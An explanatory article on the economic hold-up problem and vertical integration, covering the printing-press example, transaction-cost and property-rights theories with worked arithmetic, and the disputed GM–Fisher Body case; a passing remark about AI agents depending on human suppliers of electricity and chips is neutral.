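# The hold-up problem, vertical integration and the dependence of AI agents on human suppliers

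## What is the hold-up problem?

In economics, the hold-up problem arises when one party to a trade must spend money on something worth little outside that trade, and the other party can then demand better terms. A supplier that has built a factory beside its only large customer cannot easily move it, so the customer can press for a lower price. The customer may be just as exposed if nobody else could deliver the goods in time. Che and Sákovics (2006) define hold-up as arising when a trading partner can expropriate part of the return on a relationship-specific investment after it has been made.

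People who foresee hold-up can protect themselves by investing less, writing a long contract, or taking ownership of the supply. Economists call the last option vertical integration, in which one owner holds both a stage of supply and the stage that uses it, having either bought the supplier or built the capacity itself.

A buyer can depend on suppliers without being exposed to hold-up. A household depends on shops for its food, but if one grocer raises prices, the household can switch to another without losing anything it had invested in the first. AI agents depend on people for electricity, chips and computing, but they are exposed to hold-up only if they have something at stake with a particular supplier.

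### The printing press

The standard worked example comes from Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). An owner installs a printing press and prints for a publisher, B, at an agreed $5,500 a day. The owner's costs are $4,000 a day for the purchase of the press, spread over its life, and $1,500 a day to run it, so the agreed price exactly covers them. The press would bring him the equivalent of $1,000 a day if he moved it elsewhere. At its present site, a second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service.

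The press is a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending on equipment, location or skill that is worth much less outside one trading relationship. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) lists several forms of specificity: physical equipment, human skill, site, capacity dedicated to one buyer, brand names and timing. Some specificity exists from the first day, and some develops during the contract, as when workers learn by doing how to make one customer's product.

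A quasi-rent is what an asset earns above the least that would keep it in use once it is in place. For the press, that is the $5,500 the owner receives, less the $1,500 he spends on running it, less the $1,000 he could get by moving it, which leaves $3,000 a day. The $4,000 does not enter the sum. The owner has already spent that money, and he cannot get it back by shutting down. He needed $5,500 to justify buying the press, but with the press bolted to the floor he will keep it running for anything above $2,500. (Klein and colleagues at one point put the figure as low as $1,500, the running cost alone, which leaves out what the press could earn somewhere else.)

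Publisher B cannot take the whole $3,000, because C is waiting. If B offered less than $3,500, the owner would print for C instead. That offer from C is the owner's outside option, what he would get if he left the relationship. The appropriable quasi-rent is the part of the quasi-rent that a partner can take because the next-best partner would pay that much less. Here it is $5,500 less $3,500, or $2,000 a day. Without C, all $3,000 would be open to B, who could push the price down almost to $2,500. In symbols, with *p* the agreed price, *c* the running cost, *s* the value of the press elsewhere and *v* the second publisher's offer:

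quasi-rent = *p* − *c* − *s* = 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = 3,000

appropriable quasi-rent = *p* − max(*v*, *c* + *s*) = 5,500 − max(3,500, 2,500) = 2,000

Now B says that the newspaper business is depressed and that he will pay no more than $4,000 a day. After running costs, that would leave the owner $2,500 a day towards a press that costs him $4,000 a day, a loss of $1,500. But printing for C would leave him only $2,000, and moving the press only $1,000, so he is better off accepting B's offer.

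Klein and colleagues call B's move opportunistic behaviour, which they define as an unanticipated failure to fulfil the contract. Williamson's well-known 1985 definition of opportunism, "self-interest seeking with guile", also involves deceit, including lying, cheating and subtler ways of misleading a partner. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, objects that this gives the wrong picture of hold-up. He argues that hold-up can happen without deceit if market conditions change in a way the contract did not cover and the damage to a party's reputation is too small to stop it from taking advantage. In the example, the owner has to accept $4,000 whether or not B's newspaper is really doing badly.

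Klein's later account also resolves a problem with the 1978 definition. If opportunism is by definition unanticipated, it is hard to see how the fear of it could change anyone's plans. Klein answers that traders know there is some probability that they will face it, but not when or how.

### Why the contract does not settle it

The contract may not hold B to the $5,500 he agreed to pay, because most contracts of any length are incomplete. They leave some future events or qualities unspecified, or specify them in terms no court can verify. Williamson attributes this to what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, meaning that people try to act rationally but have a limited ability to foresee and work through everything that might happen. Williamson adds that many gaps are harmless, and that the ones that matter appear when a large disturbance hits two parties who depend on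 each other.

Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that the longer a supply contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to specify in advance what the supplier should do. It is also less desirable, since the buyer does not yet know what he will want. So the parties describe the service in general terms and leave the details for later.

Even a contract with no gaps may protect the weaker side poorly. Going to court takes time, and Klein and colleagues point out that the threat of delay during a lawsuit can itself be a bargaining weapon. Their example was the American company Westinghouse, which had cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts had not decided the resulting lawsuits, and the customers that settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts entitled them to. (They concede that, on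 one reading of the case, the parties had expected Westinghouse to back out in such conditions, and then it would not count as opportunism.)

Delay also gives the press owner a hold over the publisher, B, even though B did not pay for the press, because a newspaper has to come out on the day. If B has no other press within quick reach, the owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps after noticing that B's profits have risen. He can do this without openly breaking the agreement by claiming breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which B would find difficult to disprove. He can also threaten to remove the press. That would be illegal, and a court might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues think the threat is credible because even a very short stoppage would cost B so much.

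### How this differs from monopoly

Before the owner installed the press, any number of publishers might have bid for his services and any number of printers for publisher B's business. B gained bargaining power afterwards, once moving the press had become expensive. B now looks like a sole buyer, even though nobody has restricted entry to the market. Williamson describes this as a change from competition among large numbers of bidders at the outset to exchange between small numbers while the contract runs and when it comes up for renewal.

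The economist Oliver Hart gives an illustration in UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, a profile of Williamson on the bank's website. A coal mine is fixed in place, and any of the country's many power companies could build a plant beside it, so the market is competitive at first. Once one company has built there, the others are no longer competing, and the plant would have to ship in coal from far away if its dealings with the mine broke down. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

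Klein and colleagues distinguish appropriable quasi-rents from monopoly rents by showing that each can occur without the other. An installed press can yield an appropriable quasi-rent even in a market that anyone may enter. If the law limits the number of some asset but its owner can move it freely from one user to another, the asset earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent. Its owner can charge everyone a high price, but cannot charge one customer more because that customer has invested in dealing with him.

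The distinction affects which remedies work. Two monopolists in a chain, each adding its own margin, also have a reason to merge, but Klein and colleagues set this reason aside. Such firms could in principle get the same result from a contract based on their true costs. In the press case, the parties had already agreed on a good contract, and the difficulty was getting one of them to keep it. A second publisher at the same site willing to pay close to $5,500 would help the press owner much more than additional printers in the industry.

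### What the fear of hold-up costs

When B forces the price down to $4,000, he gains exactly what the press owner loses, and the newspaper still comes out. The waste comes from what people do beforehand to avoid hold-up, and it gives economists more reason to study the problem than the transfer alone would.

Suppose the owner, before buying the press, thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B will later cut the price to about $3,500. He would then expect $5,000 a day on average, which is $500 less than his costs, so he does not buy it. He could ask for a higher price at the start, but that would give B more to take back, and he would need about $6,170 a day to break even at the same odds. If the printing is worth less than that to B, the owner will not buy the press, even though both sides would have been content with $5,500, which covers its full cost.

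Theorists usually study a simpler version of the same problem. In the set-up that Schmitz (2012) describes as standard, two parties can produce a surplus together tomorrow, and one of them can invest today to make it larger. The investment has no value outside the relationship, and the parties cannot agree in advance on how to divide the surplus. Many models assume that they will split it equally. Suppose an improvement to the press would cost the owner $600 a day and add $1,000 a day to the surplus. He would pay the full cost but keep only $500 of the benefit, so he doesn't make the improvement, and the pair forgo a net gain of $400 a day, which is known as the underinvestment result.

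Klein and colleagues list other costs. The publisher may keep a standby press that would otherwise not be worth having. Both sides may put real resources into improving their bargaining position in case of a dispute. An owner who does not want to be locked in will choose equipment that suits many customers passably over equipment that suits one customer well. A publisher who is less sure of the quality and quantity he will receive holds larger inventories. Even people who are indifferent to risk and care only about average outcomes would do the same.

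It is less clear how large the loss is in practice. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein stresses that traders who see the danger draw up terms to reduce it, so the hold-ups that occur are the ones those terms failed to prevent. The usual model allows a single round of investment before bargaining begins. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics instead let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and show that hold-up need not lead to underinvestment if both are patient enough. The simple calculations above assume an owner who invests once and then bargains, which fits a printing press better than a partnership built up in small steps.

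### Where the idea came from

Economists described an economy in which prices direct resources, yet inside a firm a worker changes departments because someone orders him to. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can do the job. He answered that using the market has a cost, because someone has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm saves part of that cost by replacing many contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within limits.

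Coase had already thought of something very close to hold-up while visiting American businesses on a travelling scholarship in 1931–32. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) quotes a letter he wrote to a friend in March 1932 about a firm that installs expensive equipment, specialised to one product, to supply a single customer. Because the customer might take its business elsewhere or use its position to force down the price, the capital would have to earn a higher rate of interest. If the customer made the product itself, this risk would vanish, and the saving might outweigh the customer's lower efficiency in running the work. Jacob Viner, an economist at Chicago, thought the reasoning sound, but the businessmen Coase spoke to told him that contracts could deal with the risk, for instance by having the customer buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's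 plant. Coase came away doubting that specialised equipment was often an important reason for integration, and he still argued this in 2000.

Oliver Williamson returned to the question in a 1971 paper. He had worked in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, which tended to suspect that unfamiliar business arrangements were attempts at monopoly, and he thought some of them had a better explanation. He argued that ordinary market contracts work well when assets are generic, but that putting both stages of production under one management becomes increasingly advantageous as the assets become more specific and the two sides come to depend on each other.

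The name came slightly later. Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, treated public regulation as a kind of long-term contract made on behalf of many customers at once. He observed that a firm choosing a site has several possible suppliers, but once it has built there, its supplier is partly sheltered from competition and can "hold up" the firm. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup*, thinks this may be the first use of the word in the economics of contracts. Brooks, in *The holdup game*, finds an earlier use in 1924, when the economist John Commons applied it to hard bargaining that bordered on the immoral without being illegal. Brooks credits Goldberg with reviving the term.

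Klein, Crawford and Alchian acknowledged both Williamson and Goldberg. In 1978 they added a measure of how much a party stands to lose (the appropriable quasi-rent) and a set of cases. One of these, General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, later became the field's most famous and most disputed example.

### The 1978 prediction

Klein and colleagues saw two ways to protect a specific investment: a long-term contract or common ownership. The contract can rest on the courts or on the prospect of future business. Relying on the courts means paying lawyers to foresee contingencies, watching for violations and litigating them. Relying on future business works only if the tempted party's later profits from the trade, discounted to the present, are worth more than the one-time gain from reneging. Both become more expensive as the appropriable quasi-rent grows. With $2,000 a day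 at stake, the owner needs a more careful contract, or more future business for B to lose, than with $200.

Ownership has costs too, and a firm cannot own some things, notably its employees' skills. But Klein and colleagues assume that the cost of running a larger firm does not rise systematically with the appropriable quasi-rent of its assets. They call this assumption reasonable but do not prove it, and their conclusion depends on it. If the cost of contracting rises with the quasi-rent while the cost of ownership stays roughly level, then beyond some point ownership is cheaper. They therefore predict that, other things equal, firms will tend to rely on contracts where appropriable quasi-rents are low, and that common ownership will become more likely as quasi-rents rise.

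Klein and colleagues made a first rough check of their theory against the printing industry. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, because a paper is worthless a day late and so has to be printed nearby. Book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, so they generally did not own one. Magazine publishers fell in between. They mostly used other firms' presses, and Klein and colleagues expected them to do so under long-term contracts.

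## Why would owning a supplier remove hold-up, and what does ownership leave out?

The 1978 prediction that larger quasi-rents lead to common ownership assumes that a publisher who owns the press has much less to fear from the people who run it. But Klein and colleagues did not think ownership solved the problem completely. In a footnote they describe the firm as a network of contracts in which similar forces operate, and they quote the economist Frank Knight on the need to protect a corporation's members against each other's "predatory propensities".

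Economists have two accounts of what changes when a buyer takes over its supplier. In Oliver Williamson's transaction-cost theory, a common owner can give instructions where two separate firms would haggle. In the property-rights theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, a purchase only moves the right to make certain decisions from one person to another. People often confuse the two theories because both start from specific investments and incomplete contracts, but they differ on the drawbacks of ownership and on when it is worthwhile.

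### Instruction in place of haggling

Suppose publisher B buys the press in the earlier example and keeps the old owner on as its manager at a fixed salary. When something unforeseen happens, B no longer has to bargain with him over a new price. B tells him what to print and when. The manager no longer receives the price of the printing, so he gains nothing by claiming a breakdown to push it up. If the newsroom and the print room disagree over which of them should bear a cost, B decides, and neither can sue the other.

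In his Nobel lecture, Williamson separates theories about people's incentives before they commit themselves from theories, including his own, about how they manage the relationship once the contract is running. On his view, much of the waste comes from the quarrelling itself, which causes delays and prevents useful changes when two firms cannot agree on them.

Because his salary is fixed, the manager gains nothing by claiming a breakdown, but he also gains nothing by preventing one. B has to watch him, check his reports and approve his spending, and a large firm does this through layers of managers who have interests of their own. Williamson's 1985 book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, covers these problems of incentives and bureaucracy as well as the case for integration. On his account, a buyer should integrate only when haggling with a separate firm would cost more than the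 bureaucracy and weaker incentives.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with franchising, where a local operator runs an outlet under a larger firm's brand. If someone cheats, the firm can generally dismiss an employed manager more easily than it can end a franchise. But a manager who could easily lose his job has less reason than a franchisee to build up the outlet's future business. If the firm gave the manager a share of the profit and a long contract, he would effectively be a franchisee, and the firm could no longer dismiss him easily.

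### Does an employee haggle less than an owner?

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why a change of ownership should make anyone behave better. The printer who sold his press still has the same interests. If he was ready to exploit a gap in a supply contract, he may be just as ready to exploit one in an employment contract. In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, Hart similarly objects that Williamson does not explain how integration reduces opportunism. Hart adds that integration must have a cost, since otherwise nobody would use the market, but that Williamson leaves the nature of this cost unclear.

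Grossman and Hart consider a firm that buys its supplier and keeps the former owner on as manager of the new subsidiary. The firm sets the internal price equal to the old contract price and pays him the subsidiary's whole profit. He seems to have the same incentives as before, while the parent firm has gained the power to step in when the contract fails. If this worked, no merger could do harm, and one firm could absorb the whole economy without loss. Grossman and Hart are not convinced by Coase's suggestion that firms stop growing because one owner can manage only so much, since the owner could always hire another manager.

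Their answer is that the parent cannot promise to step in only when doing so is good for both sides. Suppose the parent wants a rush job that will wear out the press and cut the subsidiary's profit, which is the manager's pay. The purchase contract could forbid that order but not every harmful one, because the parent has bought the powers that nobody could list in advance. The manager knows this, so he will put less effort into building up a business whose profit the parent can reduce.

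### The right to decide where the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart define a firm as the assets it owns, and they define ownership as the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. This right is called the residual control right. Suppose a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more copies.

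They also apply this to a power station beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, and there are too many possible impurities for a contract to cover each one. The trouble later turns out to be ash. If the station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig from a deposit with less ash. If the mine owns the station, it can order the station to alter the boiler. Separate owners would have to strike a new bargain, and each would control its own equipment while they negotiated.

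Grossman and Hart assume that integration changes nothing else. It does not make contracts cheaper to write or give the parent access to new information, since a separate supplier can also agree to an audit. They also don't define integration by how workers are paid. In eighteenth-century shoemaking, workers who had sewn shoes at home moved into factories. Even if the owner paid them by the piece in both places, Grossman and Hart count the factory as more integrated because its owner also owned the machines.

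Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the power to keep other people from using an asset. A publisher who owns the press can dismiss a printer he is unhappy with and keep the press and its crew, but he would lose them too if he stopped dealing with an independent printer.

They use a yacht example to show how this affects investment. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, will pay for, and the tycoon values the result at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon afterwards. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than he spent, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, because other skippers are easy to find. An equal split then gives him 120, so he learns it.

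The chef would also learn the cuisine if he owned the yacht himself. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on something that adds 240 for the tycoon, such as studying the history of the local islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper faces the three-way split and does not invest. Both men invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, because neither can earn anything from his skill without the tycoon's business. The tycoon should therefore own it, even though he invests nothing himself.

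### The arithmetic of buying the equipment

The next example uses invented numbers and Hart and Moore's rule for dividing the gains. A firm, the investor, can spend an amount *i* on adapting its business to a part that one supplier makes. This creates value of 12√*i*, so each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. At first, the supplier owns the equipment that makes the part, and the investor's spending is worth nothing without the supplier.

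The best level of spending makes the joint surplus, 12√*i* − *i*, as large as possible. One more unit of spending adds 6/√*i* to the value and costs 1. It is worth spending more until the two are equal:

6/√*i* = 1, so √*i* = 6 and *i* = 36

The value is then 12 × 6 = 72, and the joint surplus is 72 − 36 = 36.

Now suppose that no contract can fix the spending or the division of the value. The parties bargain after the investor has spent the money, and they split the value evenly. The investor pays the whole cost and receives 6√*i*, so it chooses *i* to maximise 6√*i* − *i*:

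3/√*i* = 1, so √*i* = 3 and *i* = 9

The value is 12 × 3 = 36, and each side receives 18. After spending 9, the investor has 9 left and the supplier has 18, so the joint surplus is 27. This is 9 less than the possible joint surplus of 36, even though the two sides bargained without delay or dispute.

Next, let the investor own the equipment. If the supplier's people refused to help, the investor could run the equipment less well with someone else and get half the value, 6√*i*. This is its outside option. The supplier's help adds the other 6√*i*, which the parties split evenly, at 3√*i* each. The investor now receives 6√*i* + 3√*i* = 9√*i*, and chooses *i* to maximise 9√*i* − *i*:

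4.5/√*i* = 1, so √*i* = 4.5 and *i* = 20.25

The value is 12 × 4.5 = 54. The investor receives 40.5, which leaves 20.25 after its spending but before any payment for the equipment. The supplier gets 13.5, and the joint surplus is 33.75.

| | Spending | Value | Investor's gain | Supplier's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 36 | 72 | depends on the split | depends on the split | 36 |
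| Supplier owns the equipment | 9 | 36 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Investor owns the equipment | 20.25 | 54 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 33.75 |

Before counting the price, the sale lowers the supplier's payoff by 4.5 and raises the investor's by 11.25. Any price between these figures leaves both better off, provided that the supplier has no other use for the equipment. The sale recovers most of the lost surplus, but not all, because the investor still has to share the part of the value that depends on the supplier's people.

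The investor never runs the equipment without the supplier, but being able to do so raises its share of each unit of value from a half to three-quarters. Grossman and Hart note the same oddity in their own model, where each manager gives half his attention to an outcome that never occurs.

### What the other side loses

So far, the supplier in the example has made no investment. Suppose it can also spend an amount *j* on its people's skill, which adds another 12√*j* to the joint value. While it owns the equipment, it could get half of that extra value by selling to other customers, so by the same arithmetic as before, it spends 20.25. Once it has sold the equipment, it cannot serve anyone else, so its outside option falls to zero and it spends 9. The joint surplus from its spending drops from 33.75 to 27, a loss of 6.75. The sale added the same amount on the investor's side, so the total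 surplus is unchanged.

The result depends on whose spending matters more. If the supplier's skill added only 6√*j*, the drop would be about 1.7 and the sale would still be worthwhile. If it added 24√*j*, the drop would be 27, and the supplier should keep its equipment.

Grossman and Hart also conclude that when one firm's investment matters much more than the other's, that firm should own both sets of assets. When both investments matter, separate ownership is better because it gives each side a moderate reason to invest. They argue that integration "shifts the incentives for opportunistic and distortionary behavior" but does not remove them.

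In their model, an owner can invest too much. If talks broke down, an owner of both firms would run everything to suit itself, and its investment would pay better than when the parties use the assets for their joint benefit. Expecting this, it spends more than the investment is worth to the two parties together. Hart and Moore rule this out by assuming that a person's investment always pays at least as well when more people and more assets are available. They concede that if the assumption fails, hold-up can help by discouraging wasteful investment.

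Grossman and Hart applied their theory to the American insurance industry, where the important asset is the list of policyholders. Some agents own their lists and can move clients to another insurer, while others work from lists the insurer owns and cannot take clients with them when they leave. Agents are rewarded for keeping clients through commissions on renewals. If the insurer owns the list, it can raise its prices or let its service slip, and the agent then loses commissions he has already worked for. So agents should own the lists where renewals depend on their effort. This applies more to car and fire insurance, where policies come up for renewal often and a client may leave after a badly handled claim, than to life insurance, where clients tend to stay with their insurer.

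Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12 per cent in life insurance. Within life insurance, term policies, which must be renewed every few years, were more likely than whole-life policies to be placed with insurers that left agents the list. Both patterns fit the theory, but the evidence is suggestive, since property and casualty insurance differs from life insurance in other ways too. The economist Howard Marvel had explained a related pattern by arguing that insurers needed to stop agents from taking customers whom the insurers' advertising had brought in. Grossman and Hart reply that customers who had come for one company's product would not let an agent switch them to another.

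### Where the two theories disagree

Transaction-cost theory and property-rights theory give different answers when a great deal of money is at stake but nobody's investment responds to it. In the equipment example, suppose that the relationship also yields a fixed 1,000 that neither party can get without the other. On the transaction-cost view of Williamson and of Klein and colleagues, the case for common ownership is now much stronger, because there is more to fight over. The property-rights answer doesn't change, because each side expects another 500 whatever the investor spends. The investor still chooses 9 without the equipment and 20.25 with it, and the sale is still worth 6.75.

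Hart and Moore find that if neither side has any investment left to make, ownership affects only how they divide the proceeds. People who can bargain at no cost and know the same facts will always agree on the best use of the assets, whoever owns them. Williamson expects ownership to affect how the assets are used even then, since he does not think such bargaining is free of cost.

The property-rights theory also predicts who should buy whom, because the result depends on which side's investment matters more. The 1978 prediction is the same whichever side becomes the owner. So a study showing that firms integrate more often when their assets are more specific supports transaction-cost theory fairly directly. To test the property-rights theory, a researcher would also have to know whose investment would suffer under each arrangement.

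Hart and Moore admit that costless bargaining is a strong assumption. They also consider the case where any agreement between two people has a small chance of falling through even when both would gain from it. The best ownership pattern would then be the one that needs the fewest new agreements. People whose cooperation is crucial should still own assets, and assets that are useless apart, such as the hull and galley of a yacht, should still have one owner. These conclusions are much the same whether the loss comes from weak investment beforehand or from failed bargains afterwards.

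Bengt Holmström argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) that Hart and Moore's property-rights model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. If ownership is meant to give each person the right incentives, each asset should be owned separately, by whoever needs the incentive most. Yet modern firms own nearly all the productive assets they use, and their employees rarely own any.

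### People cannot be bought

In the equipment example, the purchase helps the investor only because the investor could get half the value without the supplier's people. If nobody else could run the equipment, the investor's outside option would still be zero, so owning the equipment would add no bargaining power. The investor would spend 9 and the supplier would take 18, as before.

In 1978, Klein and colleagues compared a firm that rents a machine with one that owns it. If the machine's owner neglects the maintenance, the renting firm may need an expensive lawsuit to prove it. A firm that owns the machine can simply dismiss the employee who neglected it. But if that employee has a special ability to maintain the machine, he can still cheat the firm. They described this as a case where integration has not gone far enough, because the firm has bought the machine but not the employee's human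 capital. No firm can buy that, since the law forbids slavery. For example, when General Motors bought Fisher Body, it acquired the plants but could not buy the skills of the Fisher brothers who ran them.

Economists call the skill and know-how that stay with people when a firm's property changes hands human assets. John Moore, in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell human assets, and argues that people influence one another through their control of physical assets. Hart and Moore explain that someone who needs a machine to be productive will try to be useful to whoever decides whether he may use it. The manager of a grocery shop is more likely to do what you want if you own the shop than if you are one of its customers, because his future livelihood then depends on you.

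An owner's influence over people therefore depends on how much they need the assets. Grossman and Hart imagine a client who buys the one-lawyer firm that serves him. He may be no more able to make the lawyer provide a special service than when the lawyer was in private practice, because the lawyer needs little besides his own knowledge, and the client has bought only the desk and the lease. In Hart and Moore's model, it makes no difference who owns the assets if every person is indispensable to every asset.

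Klein and colleagues also describe a peach farmer who could be held up even if he owned the land, the trees and the fruit. His ripe crop is worth $400,000. He has already spent $300,000 on it, and picking and transport should cost another $50,000, which leaves $50,000 as the normal return on his capital. At harvest time the pickers form a union and refuse to work for less than $390,000. If they can keep other pickers out, the farmer will do better to accept than to let the fruit rot. After paying $5,000 for transport he keeps $5,000, but he needed $350,000 to cover his earlier costs and his return. The union can do this only once, because the farmer will not invest in another crop if he expects the same again.

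An employer can hold up workers in the same way. If a worker has spent years learning skills that only one firm can use, the firm can cut his pay towards what he would earn elsewhere. Klein and colleagues think unions may form partly to protect such workers, because one organisation can watch the employer and threaten a strike more easily than each worker could alone.

The farmer could have his relatives pick the fruit, but a family is seldom the cheapest workforce. He could ask the union to put up a bond that it would forfeit if it demanded more at harvest time. He could also pay a little extra every year, so that a union known for keeping its word would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from one harvest. Klein and colleagues think people usually have to rely on some form of contract, written or unwritten, when specific skills are involved.

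## Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

Klein and colleagues published the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, a Detroit company. According to Brooks, Coase later recalled that it attracted little interest for ten years, until he questioned it at a conference in 1987. It then became the standard illustration of hold-up. In 2000 Coase argued that no hold-up had taken place, and Benjamin Klein has since given two new accounts of what Fisher Body did.

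Much of the evidence comes from the US government's 1949 lawsuit against the chemical company DuPont over its large shareholding in General Motors (GM). The trial put letters and minutes from the 1920s on the public record, along with later testimony from the people involved.

### The record from 1917 to 1926

Fred Fisher became head of the new Fisher Body Company in 1908, and five of his brothers worked with him. Most cars were open at the time, but the brothers expected demand for closed ones, and in 1910 they built 150 closed bodies for Cadillac. By 1917 they supplied Ford, Buick, Hudson, Studebaker and others, and only Ford employed more people in Detroit. GM was doing so badly that year that people talked of Fisher Body taking it over, before DuPont rescued GM with $25 million.

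In November 1917 GM agreed to buy substantially all of Fisher Body's output at cost plus 17.6 per cent, but it still worried about its future supply. In 1919 Ford placed a very large order with Fisher Body for closed bodies, and the Fisher brothers tentatively agreed with another car maker, Willys-Overland, to set up a body company in Cleveland. GM's president, William Durant, wanted the brothers inside GM, but they wanted to stay together and keep control of their business. The two sides compromised in September 1919.

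GM paid $27.6 million for new shares that gave it 60 per cent of Fisher Body. But the shares went into a five-year voting trust, whose four trustees, two from each side, could act only unanimously. GM chose half the directors and only two of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. The Fisher brothers signed employment contracts that would let them leave in 1924. Lawrence Fisher later accepted a lawyer's description of the arrangement as a "trial marriage".

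The supply contract was to run for ten years, until 1929. GM promised to buy substantially all its bodies from Fisher Body, which remained free to sell to other car makers. Coase describes the promise as covering closed bodies, while Brooks, who quotes the contract, describes it as covering open ones too. The price was again cost plus 17.6 per cent, although Durant had wanted 15, and "cost" did not include interest on invested capital. Fisher Body could not charge GM more than its other customers paid for similar bodies, or more than the average market price, and disputes over price would go to arbitration. If Fisher Body could not meet GM's needs, GM could buy bodies elsewhere or make them itself. The contract had no express terms on where new body plants would stand or who would pay for them.

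Demand then grew much faster than before. GM's output rose from about 392,000 vehicles in 1919 to 587,000 in 1924, then to 836,000 in 1925 and 1.23 million in 1926. Closed cars rose from 24 per cent of the industry's sales in 1923 to 72 per cent in 1926. Klein estimates that Fisher Body's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled over 1925 and 1926.

Fisher Body added 14 body plants between 1919 and 1924, most of them in 1922 or later. In May 1926 GM agreed to buy the 40 per cent of Fisher Body that it did not own, giving two-thirds of a GM share for each Fisher Body share. It then dissolved the company and made it a division.

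### The charge of 1978

Klein and colleagues wrote that around 1919 car makers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed, largely metal ones, which required special stamping machines. They first considered the risk to Fisher Body. Once it had bought equipment to make GM's bodies, GM could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher Body cut its price. GM's promise to buy only from Fisher Body for ten years removed this threat and made it safe for Fisher Body to invest.

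The same promise left GM vulnerable, because it could no longer switch suppliers if Fisher Body raised its price. The parties therefore fixed the price by a formula that added 17.6 per cent to running costs. The formula was imperfect because this margin depended only on running costs, yet Fisher Body's return on its capital had to come out of it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a body costs $100 in labour and materials, so GM pays $117.60, and that Fisher Body has $80 invested in plant for each body it makes in a year. The $17.60 margin is a 22 per cent return on that $80, before overheads. If demand doubles and the same plant makes twice as many bodies, Fisher Body has only $40 invested per body, and its return rises to 44 per cent. Fisher Body has done nothing wrong, but GM is paying much more than the bodies now cost to make.

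The formula also made waste profitable. Suppose a machine would save $10 of labour on each body and cost $8 in capital charges. It would be worth buying, but Fisher Body would lose by it. Its running costs would fall from $100 to $90 and its margin from $17.60 to $15.84, leaving $7.84 after it paid for the machine. Fisher Body could also profit from using a remote plant. If it spent an extra $5 on shipping a body, it could add $5.88 to GM's bill and keep 88 cents.

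Klein and colleagues wrote in 1978 that GM had two complaints about Fisher Body. GM thought the price was too high now that Fisher Body was making many more bodies with each dollar of capital, and Fisher Body refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. They concluded that GM had found the relationship "intolerable" by 1924 and had begun negotiating to buy the remaining shares. In several papers between 1984 and 1998 Klein also accused Fisher Body of waste. By 1998 he argued that it had deliberately used too much labour, and put its plants far from GM's, to earn its 17.6 per cent on the extra wages and freight.

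### Coase's rebuttal

Nobody now defends the claim about location, which was easy to check. Brooks, Coase's research assistant, looked up where Fisher Body had built its plants, and Coase listed nine that it had opened between 1922 and 1925 close to GM factories, in places such as St Louis, Buffalo and Oakland, California. Klein later corrected Coase's list, which had missed five plants, but by his own count 12 of the 14 plants added up to 1924 were near a GM factory. Brooks remarks that Klein had apparently published the claim for twenty years without looking at a list of the plants.

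The mistake came from the testimony of Alfred Sloan, GM's president in the mid-1920s. He said that GM needed a body plant beside every plant where it assembled chassis, and that the Fisher brothers "rather questioned the desirability of their putting up large amounts of capital" for these. Coase took this to mean that the two companies had disagreed about who should pay. GM paid for the plant at Tarrytown, New York, and Coase thought it had probably done the same elsewhere. In a 1922 discussion of new Chevrolet plants, Fred Fisher had suggested building them on Chevrolet's land and leasing them to Fisher Body.

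Sloan gave this evidence in 1952 and 1953, more than 25 years after the events, and GM was one of the defendants. The government was trying to show that GM had bought Fisher Body to direct Fisher Body's glass purchases to DuPont. Sloan therefore had a reason to emphasise the operating problems the purchase had solved. His testimony is still evidence of how GM saw the matter, but letters written at the time deserve more weight.

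Coase argued mostly from plausibility that Fisher Body had not used wasteful methods. Sloan had not mentioned such methods in the testimony Klein cited. They would have raised the cost of the bodies that Fisher Body sold to other car makers and cut its profits on those sales. GM had its own engineers and would hardly have paid for badly equipped plants. It also appointed most of Fisher Body's finance committee, which had to approve such spending. And GM kept promoting the Fisher brothers. It made Fred Fisher a director in 1921 and put him on its executive committee in 1922. Two more brothers joined the board and the committee in 1924, and Lawrence became head of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thought it ludicrous that GM would have given such jobs to men who were overcharging it.

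Brooks adds more direct evidence. The 1919 contract required Fisher Body to use modern and efficient methods, and there are signs that it did. Such a requirement is hard to enforce, so it is weak evidence by itself, but no one has produced evidence of deliberate waste.

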